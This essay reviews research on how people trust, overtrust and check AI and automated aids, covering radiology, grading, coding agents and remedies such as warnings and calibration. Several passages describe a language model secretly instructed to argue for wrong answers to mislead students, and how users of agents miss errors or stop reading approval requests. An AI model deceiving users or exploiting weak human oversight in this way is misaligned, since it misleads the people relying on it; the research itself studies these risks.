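Some errors reduce trust in a system more than others. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson tested this in *Automation failures on tasks easily performed by operators undermine trust in automated aids* (2006), in which participants looked for targets with the help of an automated aid, again not a neural network. In the first experiment, one group's aid missed targets that were easy to see, while the other group's missed only difficult ones. People whose aid missed easy targets trusted it less and disagreed with it more often on difficult trials, where they were most likely to need its help. In a second experiment, false alarms on easy trials had a similar effect. In both experiments, people who saw errors on easy trials performed worse overall.

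The Bayesian example offers an explanation. A user might expect a working aid to miss one in 200 easy targets but one in ten difficult ones. The two columns of the table then describe the same user after each kind of error. She would be 84% sure that the aid is broken after it missed an easy target, but only 21% sure after it missed a difficult one.

Judging by failures on easy tasks is sensible for a human colleague, and perhaps for an aid that has difficulty with the same tasks as its user. For a neural network it can be badly wrong, as it was when Dreyfuss and Raux's participants judged ChatGPT by its failures on easy mathematics problems. Users of their parenting chatbot likewise lost more trust in it after strange errors than after reasonable ones.

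A network can lose more trust than its error rate warrants. Suppose two networks each misread ten films in 100. The first misreads ten that look difficult to a radiologist, while the second misreads five difficult films and five obvious ones. The radiologist will probably think the second network is much worse, and she may start to ignore it on faint shadows where it performs well. But the obvious errors are also less likely to harm her patients, because she is more likely to notice and correct them.

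### Distrust of other systems

A user who has seen one network fail may also become suspicious of others. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, each in a different setting, that compared reactions to an AI's error with reactions to a similar error by a person. The AI's error lowered participants' opinion of other AI systems more than the person's error lowered their opinion of other people, apparently because participants saw AI as inflexible and unable to learn from its mistakes.

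Both of these beliefs are partly true. An ordinary image classifier keeps making the same error until a developer retrains it, while a person who hears about a mistake can at least try to avoid repeating it.

Generalising from one network to another can also be reasonable. Two hospitals that buy the same product use networks with the same weights, and so the same faults. Separately designed networks can also make the same errors. Geirhos and colleagues found that some pairs of networks shared far more of their errors than two people did, so one network's error was better evidence of how the other would perform than one person's error was for another person.

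How much an error in one system should lower trust in another depends on what the two have in common. If a chest X-ray network fails on films from portable scanners, it is wise to test a rival product on the same kind of film. The failure gives much less reason to doubt a spam filter. People who think of "AI" as one thing with one level of ability may not make this distinction, and the makers of a good system may then lose customers because of somebody else's bad one.

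### Whether trust recovers

In the Bayesian example, correct answers restore trust. Each one makes it less likely that the system is broken, and after seven in a row the optimistic user's suspicion is back below its original 5%. The other user, whose trust fell less, needs only three.

Experiments with automated driving show a similar recovery. In *The More You Know* (2019), Kraus, Scholz and colleagues repeatedly asked people about their trust during an automated drive in a simulator. Trust rose over the first few interactions, fell after a malfunction and then returned as the system drove on without error. Trust also fell temporarily when the system asked the driver to take over, although such requests can be part of normal operation. Trust did not fall after a malfunction among drivers who had received fuller information about the system beforehand.

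These drivers had to stay in the simulator. Someone who can switch a system off may never see the run of good performance that would restore her trust. In Dietvorst and colleagues' study, participants made one choice that covered all the remaining predictions, and received no feedback while making those predictions. The study therefore shows that errors can put people off an algorithm, but not how long the effect would last if they had to work with it every day.

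Recovery of trust after an error is not always desirable, because error-free use is good evidence only about the conditions in which it took place. Suppose a car's automation brakes correctly except when the sun is low. After a failure one evening, a week of faultless driving at midday might fully restore the driver's trust, although it provides no information about how the car will behave when the sun is low again.

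### Errors that nobody points out

An error can change a user's trust only if the user finds out about it. In all the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, the correct answer appeared on the screen. Chatbot users rarely see the correct answer, and Jones and colleagues tested what happens without it.

In one experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions on physics, probability and similar subjects, then discussed five of them with an adviser. The instructions did not tell students that the adviser was GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI that is no longer available. The model was secretly instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it was always right for some students, right half the time for others and always wrong for the rest. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student, on a question the student had been very unsure about. All the students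 learned the correct answer after every conversation. A second experiment, with 128 students, was the same except that they never learned the correct answers.

| Adviser's record in the first four conversations | Took its side in the fifth, with feedback | Took its side in the fifth, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

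Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row had no detectable effect on whether students sided with the adviser. The effect was clear when students got feedback, but most still sided with an adviser they had just seen fail all four times. This is probably partly because students were unsure about the last question. In the fourth conversation, which covered questions they had felt very sure about, only 35% of those who disagreed with this adviser adopted its view.

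The students who received no feedback had some awareness of the errors. When they later rated how often the adviser had said something incorrect, on a scale from 1 to 7, they gave the always-right adviser 3.0 and the always-wrong one 4.0. These ratings alone would suggest that they had noticed the difference, but their decisions in the last conversation did not reflect it.

Whether feedback helps people judge an automated aid seems to depend on its form. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet and colleagues had students look for camouflaged soldiers with the help of an automated aid. Students considered the aid trustworthy at first, but came to distrust even reliable aids after seeing them make errors. In the second of the paper's three studies, students relied on the aid appropriately only if they received feedback and could not see the aid's individual errors. People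 may remember a vivid mistake, such as the aid missing a soldier in plain view, longer than many correct answers. Someone who sees only the aid's overall record can compare it with their own.

A good record that users can see also poses a danger. In a third experiment, with 420 students, Jones and colleagues based each student's last conversation on a question the student had answered correctly. The students' average confidence in these answers was 95%. The adviser now always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers also randomly assigned students to receive feedback or not, which ruled out the possibility that the two earlier groups had been different kinds of people. The table covers the students who had full conversations.

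| | Adviser right in the first four conversations | Adviser wrong in the first four conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up the correct answer, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Gave up the correct answer, without feedback | 38% | 48% |

The difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. But feedback protected students whose adviser had been wrong, while those whose adviser had been right were misled more often with feedback than without it. Two-thirds of the latter group abandoned a correct answer they had been almost certain of. They had checked the adviser four times and found it correct each time, so they had good reason to trust it when it made its first error.

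## How expecting reliability weakens checking

The students who gave up a correct answer had thought about the question, but a radiologist who trusts her network can miss its errors without thinking about the film at all. She may be on the phone when the results come in, search only the spot the network has marked, or glance at a film that needs a minute's study. She may also see pneumonia that the network missed and decide that she must be mistaken. Expecting few errors can lead to any of these lapses, but so can a long queue or a lack of training.

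### Watching a machine while doing other work

The classic experiment comes from aircraft cockpit research and used an ordinary program, not a neural network. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had 24 adults do three jobs at once on a computer. They kept a drifting target centred with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks, and supervised a program that monitored four gauges and corrected most faults. When the program missed a fault, the participant had ten seconds to notice it and press a key.

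Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. The program caught 14 of them in every block for one group of participants, and nine for another. For a third group, it alternated between 14 and nine from one block to the next. The researchers told all participants that the program was not completely reliable.

People using a program whose reliability varied soon caught more than 80% of the faults it missed. People using a program with steady reliability caught significantly fewer in every block after the first. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the program off without warning. The steady groups then improved but still did not catch up, although all the groups had spotted faults equally well during practice.

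Whether the steady program missed two faults per block or seven made no significant difference. This is some evidence against the idea that people stop watching because they expect few errors, since a program that misses seven faults in 16 is clearly unreliable. The researchers' explanation was that people form a fixed view of a machine early on and don't revisit it unless something changes. But each group had so few participants that the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of reliability.

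Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments of this kind with 40 people. Those with a steady program did substantially worse after about 20 minutes, but only when they also had the other two jobs. When the gauges were their only task, participants very efficiently caught the faults the program missed, whichever program they had. People with several jobs must keep deciding where to look next, and a machine that never changes gives them no reason to look at it more often. In the 1992 experiment, all groups also had instructions to concentrate on the other two jobs. This may have lowered everyone's results, but it can't explain the difference between the groups.

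Drivers whose cars steer themselves also have to watch a machine that mostly works. In March 2018 a Tesla Model X using the Autopilot driver-assistance system steered out of its lane on a motorway in Mountain View, California. It hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 miles an hour, and the driver died. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation and a Crash Attenuator* (2020), found that the car had detected no hands on the wheel for the last six seconds and that the driver neither braked nor steered away. It attributed the crash to Autopilot's limitations and the driver's failure to respond. It concluded that he failed to respond because he was distracted, probably by a game on his phone, and relied too much on the system.

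The driver had told his family that the car had steered towards the same barrier before. He had good reason to expect an error there, but this didn't help him because he was apparently not looking at the road. One crash can't show how common this is, and investigators can only infer what a dead driver was thinking. But the crash is consistent with the experiments, in which people also knew that the machine made errors and missed them while doing something else.

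### Using the output in place of a search

A radiologist may study a film with full attention and still miss a pneumonia because she has let the network's output guide where she looks. Automation bias of this sort can cause two kinds of error. She may overlook something because the network did not flag it (an *omission error*), or she may act on a false alarm despite evidence against it (a *commission error*).

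Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives figures from an experiment with flight instruments. When a computer aid failed to prompt an action that the gauges clearly called for, participants missed about 41% of these events, compared with only 3% for people without the aid. When the aid prompted a wrong action, the error rate was 65%, even though the instruments contradicted the prompt. These figures are second-hand, from a trade magazine.

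*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* describes a study that compared how people handled the same events with and without an aid. This is a strong design because it shows how people would have done without help. The study concluded that omission errors came from having the aid, not from general carelessness. The aid also modestly improved performance on the events where it made no error.

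Such an aid helps only if it rarely fails. Suppose people respond correctly to every correct prompt, miss 41% of events when the aid fails to prompt them, and miss 3% when they have no aid. If the aid fails to prompt them for a share *f* of events, they miss 0.41 × *f* of all events. That is less than 3% only if *f* is below about 7%. With an aid that prompted them for 90% of events, they would miss 4.1%, compared with 3% without it. In practice they would also miss some events after a correct prompt, so the aid would have to fail even less often.

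### Measuring overreliance

Many experiments have no group working without the aid, so researchers usually compare how often people err when the aid is wrong with how often they err when it is right. In the 2001 camouflage experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, those rates were 27% and 13%. The 14-percentage-point difference looks like the effect of following bad advice.

A difference like that can also arise when people ignore the aid, because the cases where it fails may be hard for people too. In the invented example below, people never see the aid's answers, and they get 10% of the easy cases and 40% of the hard ones wrong.

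| | Aid wrong | Aid right |
|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 40 | 760 |
| Hard cases | 80 | 120 |
| People's errors, without seeing the aid | 36 of 120 (30%) | 124 of 880 (14%) |

A researcher using the usual test would find a 16-point gap here and attribute it to the aid, even though nobody had looked at the aid. Researchers can avoid this mistake by randomly choosing which cases the aid gets wrong, or by giving the same cases to people without an aid.

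The test can also miss overreliance, because neural networks often fail on cases that people find easy. If all 120 of the aid's errors were on easy cases, people working alone would get 10% of those cases wrong and about 17% of the rest. If people using the aid then got 17% wrong in both groups, the test would show no gap, even though the aid had led them into errors on cases they would have got right alone.

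### When less checking is reasonable

A radiologist who checks less because her network is good isn't necessarily making a mistake. If she reads a share *s* of the films, chosen at random, and catches a share *c* of the network's errors on the films she reads, then:

errors left = errors made by the network × (1 − *s* × *c*)

With a catch rate of 80%, the results for 1,000 films are:

| Network's errors | She reads every film | She reads one film in five |
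|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 left | 42 left |
| 10 | 2 left | 8.4 left |

Fewer errors remain when she reads one film in five with the better network than when she reads every film with the worse one. But she also catches fewer errors per hour with the better network. In an experiment described in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), radiologists took an average of 2.79 minutes per patient. At that speed she would catch one error every 70 minutes with the worse network and one in nearly six hours with the better one. Whether six hours is too long to spend on one error depends on what happens to the patient if she misses it, and on what else she could do with the time.

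People do seem to make this kind of judgement. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who said they checked less when little was at stake or when the system had been doing well. One described examining an AI's work at first and then leaving it to work on its own.

The danger is misjudging the network's error rate. If the radiologist believes that the network makes ten errors in 1,000 films when it really makes 50, she will read one film in five and expect about eight errors to get through, but 42 will. She will also catch eight errors in the 200 films she reads, when she expected one or two, which should make her suspicious.

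That warning depends on her reading the 200 films carefully. If expecting few errors also makes her read faster, so that her catch rate falls from 80% to 20%, she will find only two errors. That is close to what she expected, so she has no reason to suspect that 48 others have got through.

### Doctors who doubt their own reading

An expert can examine a film properly, reach the right answer and then drop it because the machine's answer is different, as some of the students advised by a chatbot did. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

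| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This is the usual measure, so harder films could explain part of the drop from 80% to 20%, but they would have to be extraordinarily hard to explain all of it. Experience made a large difference when the suggestions were wrong but almost none when they were right, so a hospital that tested its staff only with correct suggestions would not learn which staff could catch an error.

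In an experiment that Agarwal and colleagues first reported in 2023, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford, sometimes with a neural network's probabilities beside the image and sometimes without. The researchers measured accuracy against the average opinion of five specialists. The network was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities moved the radiologists' own estimates about 18% closer to the network's but did not make them more accurate on average.

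This average combines gains and losses that roughly cancel out. The network's output helped when it showed high confidence that a condition was absent, and when the radiologist had been unsure. It did harm when the network gave a mid-range probability, and when the radiologist alone had been confident that nothing was there.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who combines evidence perfectly. They worked with odds (a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4) and a formula for how a person revises them:

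log(new odds) = *b* × log(strength of the network's evidence) + *d* × log(own odds)

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the network's output would be if the patient were ill than if they were healthy. Someone who weighs both sources properly has *b* and *d* equal to 1. A *b* above 1 means giving the network too much weight. The radiologists' *d* was close to 1, but their *b* was below 1, so they gave the network too little weight.

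Their second mistake was to treat the network's output as independent of what they had seen themselves. For example, a radiologist checking for a condition that 10% of patients have might study a faint shadow, dismiss it, and put the chance of illness at 5%. The network's output is 40%. Compared with the 10% starting point, this multiplies the odds by six, and if she accepts it in full, her estimate rises from 5% to 24%. Even with a *b* of only 0.5, it more than doubles, to 11%. But if the network's output depends on the same shadow she already considered, it gives her no new information and she should stay at 5%. She can therefore trust the network too little in general and still abandon a correct reading because of it.

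These results suggest that believing a machine is reliable does not by itself make experts follow it. The radiologists had read about the network's good results and seen 50 examples of its output, and only 16% of those who answered a later survey thought it inaccurate, yet they gave it too little weight. They did not put in less effort either, since they took 4% longer when they had its help. Knowing that they were taking part in research may have made them more careful than usual, though the absence of any danger to patients could have made them less careful.

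The findings of the two radiology experiments can both be correct. Dratsch and colleagues supplied a definite rating that was deliberately wrong, while the Stanford films came with the network's probabilities, including any errors it actually made. It is easier to partly agree with a probability such as 40% than with a definite rating.

Doctors may not notice that an AI system's label is wrong even when they see the results of treatment. The health technology site DHInsights reports on two experiments in which an AI system labelled fictitious patients as likely or unlikely to respond to a medicine. The labels were meaningless, and the doctors could have discovered this from the patients' outcomes. In the second experiment, patients recovered just as often without the medicine as with it. The doctors did not notice, and they did no better than members of the public had in an earlier study.

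### Teachers who left harsh grades standing

Doctors have to interpret a blurred image, so some of their errors are understandable, but the Greek teachers who accepted harsh grades from an AI had a much easier task. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed each of 1,339 teachers one piece of student work with a grade of 5 out of 10 and five answers already marked as correct or incorrect. The fair grade was 8 in half the cases, where four answers were correct, and 2 in the other half, where only one was correct. The researchers told some teachers that the grade came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI, then asked the teachers for their own grades.

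| | Average distance from the fair grade, "colleague" | Average distance from the fair grade, "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Grade too harsh by 3 points | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| Grade too lenient by 3 points | 1.93 | 1.81 |

For harsh grades, the raw difference between the labels is 0.2 points, or about 14%. After adjustment for the teachers' subject, region and other characteristics, the estimated difference is 0.3 points, or 22%, the figure given in the paper's summary. For lenient grades, the difference could easily be due to chance.

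The label matters less than the grade itself. Teachers who believed a colleague had given the harsh grade still ended up 1.39 points away from a mark they could have worked out by counting. On average they closed just over half of the gap between the harsh grade and that mark, and those who saw the AI label closed just under half. Any first number seems to pull later judgements towards it, and the AI label added to that pull.

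There is only weak evidence on why the label made teachers less critical of an AI's harsh grade. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou thinks people read strictness in an AI as competence. The paper attributes more than half of the effect to teachers seeing the harsh AI as more able. But it also reports that teachers rated human graders as more able than algorithms in both the harsh and the lenient cases, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The teachers gave these ratings after choosing their grades, so they may have been justifying a decision. When asked about AI in general, they were on average neutral about whether it could grade fairly and slightly unwilling to let it try.

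### Checks that could not reveal the error

Someone who supervises an *agent*, an AI system that carries out a task in many steps on its own, often has more to check than a grade or a film. Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people six short programming tasks each. A coding agent wrote each program, and the participant had to make sure it met the requirements before handing it over. In two of the tasks, the program contained a hidden defect but passed the automatic tests that participants had to run. Participants were told in the instructions that these tests covered only basic functions.

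Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which there was a result. They had not simply skipped the checking.

| How far participants got | Tasks with a hidden defect |
|---|---|
| All tasks | 71 |
| Made at least one check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

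Participants fixed the other two defects without a check aimed at the task's own risks. One task shows why ordinary checks were not enough. The program was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, and neither would a sensible test of cancelled charges. A test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In 23 of the 71 tasks, participants did only general checks, such as asking the agent to look over its own code.

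People who missed a defect were usually sure of their work, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures (79%). Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Of the 16 people who caught one hidden defect and missed another, ten said they had been more thorough on the one they caught.

Participants spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they found the defect (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8). They must have spent some of this extra time on repairs, so the difference in search time was smaller.

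In two other tasks the automatic tests failed and a comment explained the problem. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after such a failure, but only one of 11 when one correct program came in between. This suggests that people check more carefully after a visible error, but that a single success is enough to undo the effect. The second figure comes from only six people, though, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

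### Time pressure, volume and skill

If people miss defects mainly because they trust the agent, they should find more when they trust it less. After the first three tasks, participants saw which of their programs had failed. The share of hidden defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, but their average confidence fell only from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5. They made extra checks about as often as before but chose them better. Some participants said the bad results had made them suspicious, but they had also had practice, and the study can't separate the two effects.

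Skill seems to matter at least as much. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so these percentages are rough, but the trend matches the mammogram results. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Teachers who were younger or more confident with technology were more likely to leave an AI's harsh grade unchanged, though some of the differences between groups of teachers were too uncertain to rely on.

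The evidence on time pressure is weaker. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said that when rushing, it was enough to get the job done, even at lower quality. A participant in the programming study explained that the tasks felt unimportant and didn't deserve more effort. These are people's own accounts, and the researchers didn't vary the time available in either part of the study. In the cockpit experiments, researchers did vary the workload. When they took away the two other jobs, the effect of a steady program disappeared, although the program was as steady as before. This suggests that a fixed view of a machine does most harm when people are busy.

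*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents make all of these problems worse. An agent may ask for permission so often that its user stops reading the requests, a problem known as approval fatigue. It may also produce plans, commands and text faster than anyone can read them, so a user may approve everything even while expecting many errors.

Mitchell and colleagues also revive an argument that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made in 1983. The more work a machine takes over, the less practice people get at doing it, and the less prepared they are to step in when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues base their position on other people's research, some of it preliminary, and don't measure how quickly such skills fade. However, one of the 12 interviewed users said their programming was getting rusty because AI now wrote all the code.

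Even when a check reveals an error, users may lack the skill to understand or fix it. In five of the programming tasks, participants had a result on the screen that revealed the defect but did not understand what it meant. In four more, they recognised the defect but could not fix it. A lower opinion of the agent would have helped them little at that point, since they had already looked in the right place.

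## What makes expectations and checking more accurate

A hospital that wants fewer of its network's errors to affect patients could warn the radiologist about them, explain why they happen, display the network's confidence or change the order in which she works. Any of these may change how much she trusts the network, but it is harder to get her to follow it more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong.

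### A test for remedies

The figures below are invented. Suppose the network labels 1,000 films "pneumonia" or "clear" and gets 100 wrong. The radiologist makes an error whenever she follows a wrong answer or overrules a right one.

| | Right answers she follows (of 900) | Wrong answers she follows (of 100) | Her errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any remedy | 855 | 60 | 105 |
| After a general warning | 810 | 50 | 140 |
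| After a talk praising the network | 891 | 90 | 99 |
| After a remedy that works | 873 | 40 | 67 |

The warning makes her more suspicious of right answers as well as wrong ones. She follows ten fewer wrong answers but overrules 45 more right ones, so she makes more errors overall. The hospital might still want the warning if following a wrong answer did more than 4.5 times as much harm as overruling a right one.

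Praise has the opposite effect. She makes slightly fewer errors because the network is usually right, but she catches only ten of its mistakes instead of 40. If a study reported only her overall accuracy, this would look like an improvement. Only the last remedy helps her tell the network's right answers from its wrong ones, and a study can show this only if it reports results for the two separately.

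### Warnings and explanations

Many chatbots display a warning that they can make mistakes. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research on whether people notice chatbots' false answers and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues, the standard ChatGPT warning had no detectable effect on how medical students used the chatbot's diagnostic advice.

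An experiment by Bo and colleagues, also described in the review, comes closer to the second row of the table. It tested three remedies on 400 people who were solving logic problems or estimating numbers from images: a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of words with high model uncertainty, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. All three reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the task, but they generally didn't make people better at choosing when to rely on the model. In some conditions, people became more confident after a poor choice.

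More specific information seems to work better. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Cabrera and colleagues in which reading descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail improved people's error detection and appropriate reliance in three kinds of task. A radiologist who is told only that a network can make mistakes has no reason to re-read one film instead of another, but she knows where to look if she is told that it often misses pneumonia on films from portable scanners. Dreyfuss and Raux's "black box" description of an AI was less specific and also improved people's choices in one experiment, but those people could see the AI's results as they went along.

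But someone must first discover where the network fails, which may mean looking through the images by hand, as Zech and colleagues did.

Explaining why a system fails can backfire. In the third study of their 2003 paper on camouflaged soldiers, Dzindolet and colleagues told some students why the automated aid might make mistakes. These students trusted the aid more, whether it was better or worse than they were at the task. Perhaps an error with a known cause seemed less alarming. That would be a good reason to keep using an accurate aid, but not an inaccurate one.

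According to the review, a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources or the explanations visibly contradicted themselves. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation may only make it feel complete.

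### Displaying better confidence scores

Developers can correct an overconfident network so that its confidence scores match its accuracy, but users may not behave any differently. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues tested this in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), using neural networks that predicted rain and loan repayment. In the rain task, 150 people saw a forecast and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the loan task, 175 people rated how likely they would be to approve a loan, then saw the network's prediction and could change their rating. Everyone judged 20 cases and saw the real outcome after each.

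Calibration reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 8.9 to 0.8 percentage points for rain, and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans. It did not notably change how much people trusted the network or how closely their decisions followed its predictions. The original gaps were fairly small, so participants may have had little chance of noticing them in 20 cases.

The researchers then adjusted the calibrated scores to allow for people's tendency to treat very high probabilities as lower than they are and very low ones as higher. If people react to "90%" as though it meant 80%, the software can display 90% when the true figure is 80%. With this adjustment, people's decisions followed the predictions significantly more closely than with calibration alone, though their stated trust again did not change.

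Nizri and colleagues measured only how closely decisions followed the network, so this result doesn't show that people became better at spotting wrong predictions. Following the network more closely was probably sensible in the rain task, where participants had no other information, but a loan officer may have information that the network lacks. The adjusted scores are also false if read literally, so they would mislead anyone who used them in a calculation.

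### Learning from repeated feedback

Users might instead learn to correct bad confidence scores themselves. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people watch a one-second animation of coloured dots. An AI then named the colour with the most dots and stated its confidence, and participants judged whether the AI was right. Each colour had the same number of dots, so only the confidence score could help. After each of the 50 trials, participants learned whether they had judged correctly.

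The AI was right half the time for everyone, but different groups saw different confidence scores. In the "reversed" group, high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong.

| AI's confidence | People's accuracy, first ten trials | People's accuracy, last ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

In the standard group, the share of right answers people accepted rose from 72% to 90%, and the share of wrong answers they accepted fell from 48% to 18%. People with the overconfident AI learned to discount its scores, and the share of its wrong answers they accepted fell from 62% to 19%.

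The reversed scores were harder. The group improved on average, but in the last 20 trials 44% of its members were still right at most 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. According to Li and Steyvers' model of the learning process, the people who struggled ended up ignoring the scores, while those who succeeded learned to read them backwards.

These were nearly ideal conditions for learning. The scores separated right from wrong answers so well that a perfect user could have judged 97% of the answers correctly, whereas many real networks' scores are much less informative. The AI made about 25 errors in 50 trials. A radiologist whose network errs about once in 50 films would learn of that error only if somebody told her the correct diagnosis.

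A hospital could give a radiologist more practice at spotting a network's errors by mixing films that the network had misread with others. The evidence for such training is suggestive at best. Feedback on failures may have helped the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, but the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study saw examples of the network's output beforehand and still did not benefit from that output on average.

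Practice of this kind could also create a new false expectation. If half the training films contain an error, the radiologist may start to expect errors in half of all films. The hospital would also have to tell her how often errors normally occur.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

Another approach is to change the task so that people have to think before they can follow the machine. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs with 199 people online. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested a replacement and explained it, but for a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the right ingredient.

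In the ordinary designs, the suggestion appeared immediately, sometimes with a confidence score. In the other three designs, people had to make their own choice before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to request it. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Three designs that encourage thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
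| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The new designs clearly reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, but people with no AI still did much better on the meals where the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so people must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. Since three-quarters of the suggestions were correct, the averages imply that people found the right ingredient in about 67% of the meals with correct suggestions when using the new designs, compared with 72% when using the ordinary ones. This is a better tradeoff than the general warning produced in the invented example.

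The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is the best. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do better with systems they liked and trusted less. The benefit was greatest for people who enjoy difficult thinking, so the designs may help least when users are already inclined to take shortcuts.

Recording her own reading before she sees the network's also stops a radiologist from simply copying it, and keeps any disagreement visible. But she then has to read every film. At the 2.79 minutes per patient that Agarwal and colleagues measured, 1,000 patients would take her over 46 hours. A hospital that bought the network to save her time would lose most of that saving.

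### Holding people responsible

People might check more carefully if they were held responsible for the result. Lawyers already are, and courts in several countries have punished some for filing documents with citations that an AI had invented. False citations still keep reaching the courts. Blanchard and colleagues cite a public database that listed 1,434 cases of AI hallucinations in legal proceedings by May 2026.

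That figure is a count of failures, so it can't show whether the threat of punishment works. Nobody knows how many more false citations lawyers would have filed without that threat, or how many documents they checked properly. The figure does show that lawyers don't reliably catch false citations even when they are held responsible for them.

How well people check a network also depends on which errors they are held responsible for. If a hospital investigates every case in which a radiologist wrongly overrules the network, but blames the network when she wrongly follows it, she has a reason to follow it even when she has doubts. A fairer rule would judge both errors by the harm they cause.

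The organisation that supplies a system can also be held responsible for its errors. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. This liability gives companies a reason to make their chatbots more accurate, which may do more good than asking each customer to check the answers.

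### Help that works mainly when the AI is right

Several newer methods try to make checking easier by showing people more of what the AI has done. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with more than 420 ordinary people on questions about science, long texts, facts and possible deception. On the questions used to test combinations of the two, the model was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority vote of the people who answered each question was right 49.9% of the time.

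The researchers tested their methods of helping people on questions where the model had low confidence, since people seemed most likely to contribute there. In one method, people saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, which beat the model's 37.7% by less than one question out of the 122 tested.

| | Change in people's accuracy |
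|---|---|
| Questions the model got right | +17.4 percentage points |
| Questions the model got wrong | +5.3 percentage points, not statistically significant |

About two-thirds of the total gain therefore came from questions the model got right. People followed its good answers more often, but no clear evidence shows that they became better at rejecting its bad ones. The smaller gain on questions the model got wrong may still be real, since chance could easily hide an effect of that size in so few questions. People could have used the second answer when the first was wrong, but they tended to settle on the first even when the second was correct.

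In another method, the model divided each question into parts, and people answered the parts it had low confidence in. This did not produce the same imbalance, and it helped considerably with questions about long texts, but it did not help detect deception. For a suspicious conversation about gardening, the model might give people questions about the gardening advice but none about whether the AI in the conversation was being deceptive. The study used only one model, and its participants were not specialists, so experts might benefit more.

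Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tried to help people review the work of an AI agent that searches the web. The usual display was a long record of the agent's steps, with screenshots. The new one added a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant steps. In the final study, 12 employees of a large technology company each reviewed four results with each display, and half the results were wrong.

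| | Usual display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time to recognise a wrong result | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong result (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The gain in accuracy was two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong results with both displays, so the two extra correct judgements were about right results. The new display seems to have made participants faster and more confident without helping them catch more errors. The study had 12 participants, so none of these differences is precise.

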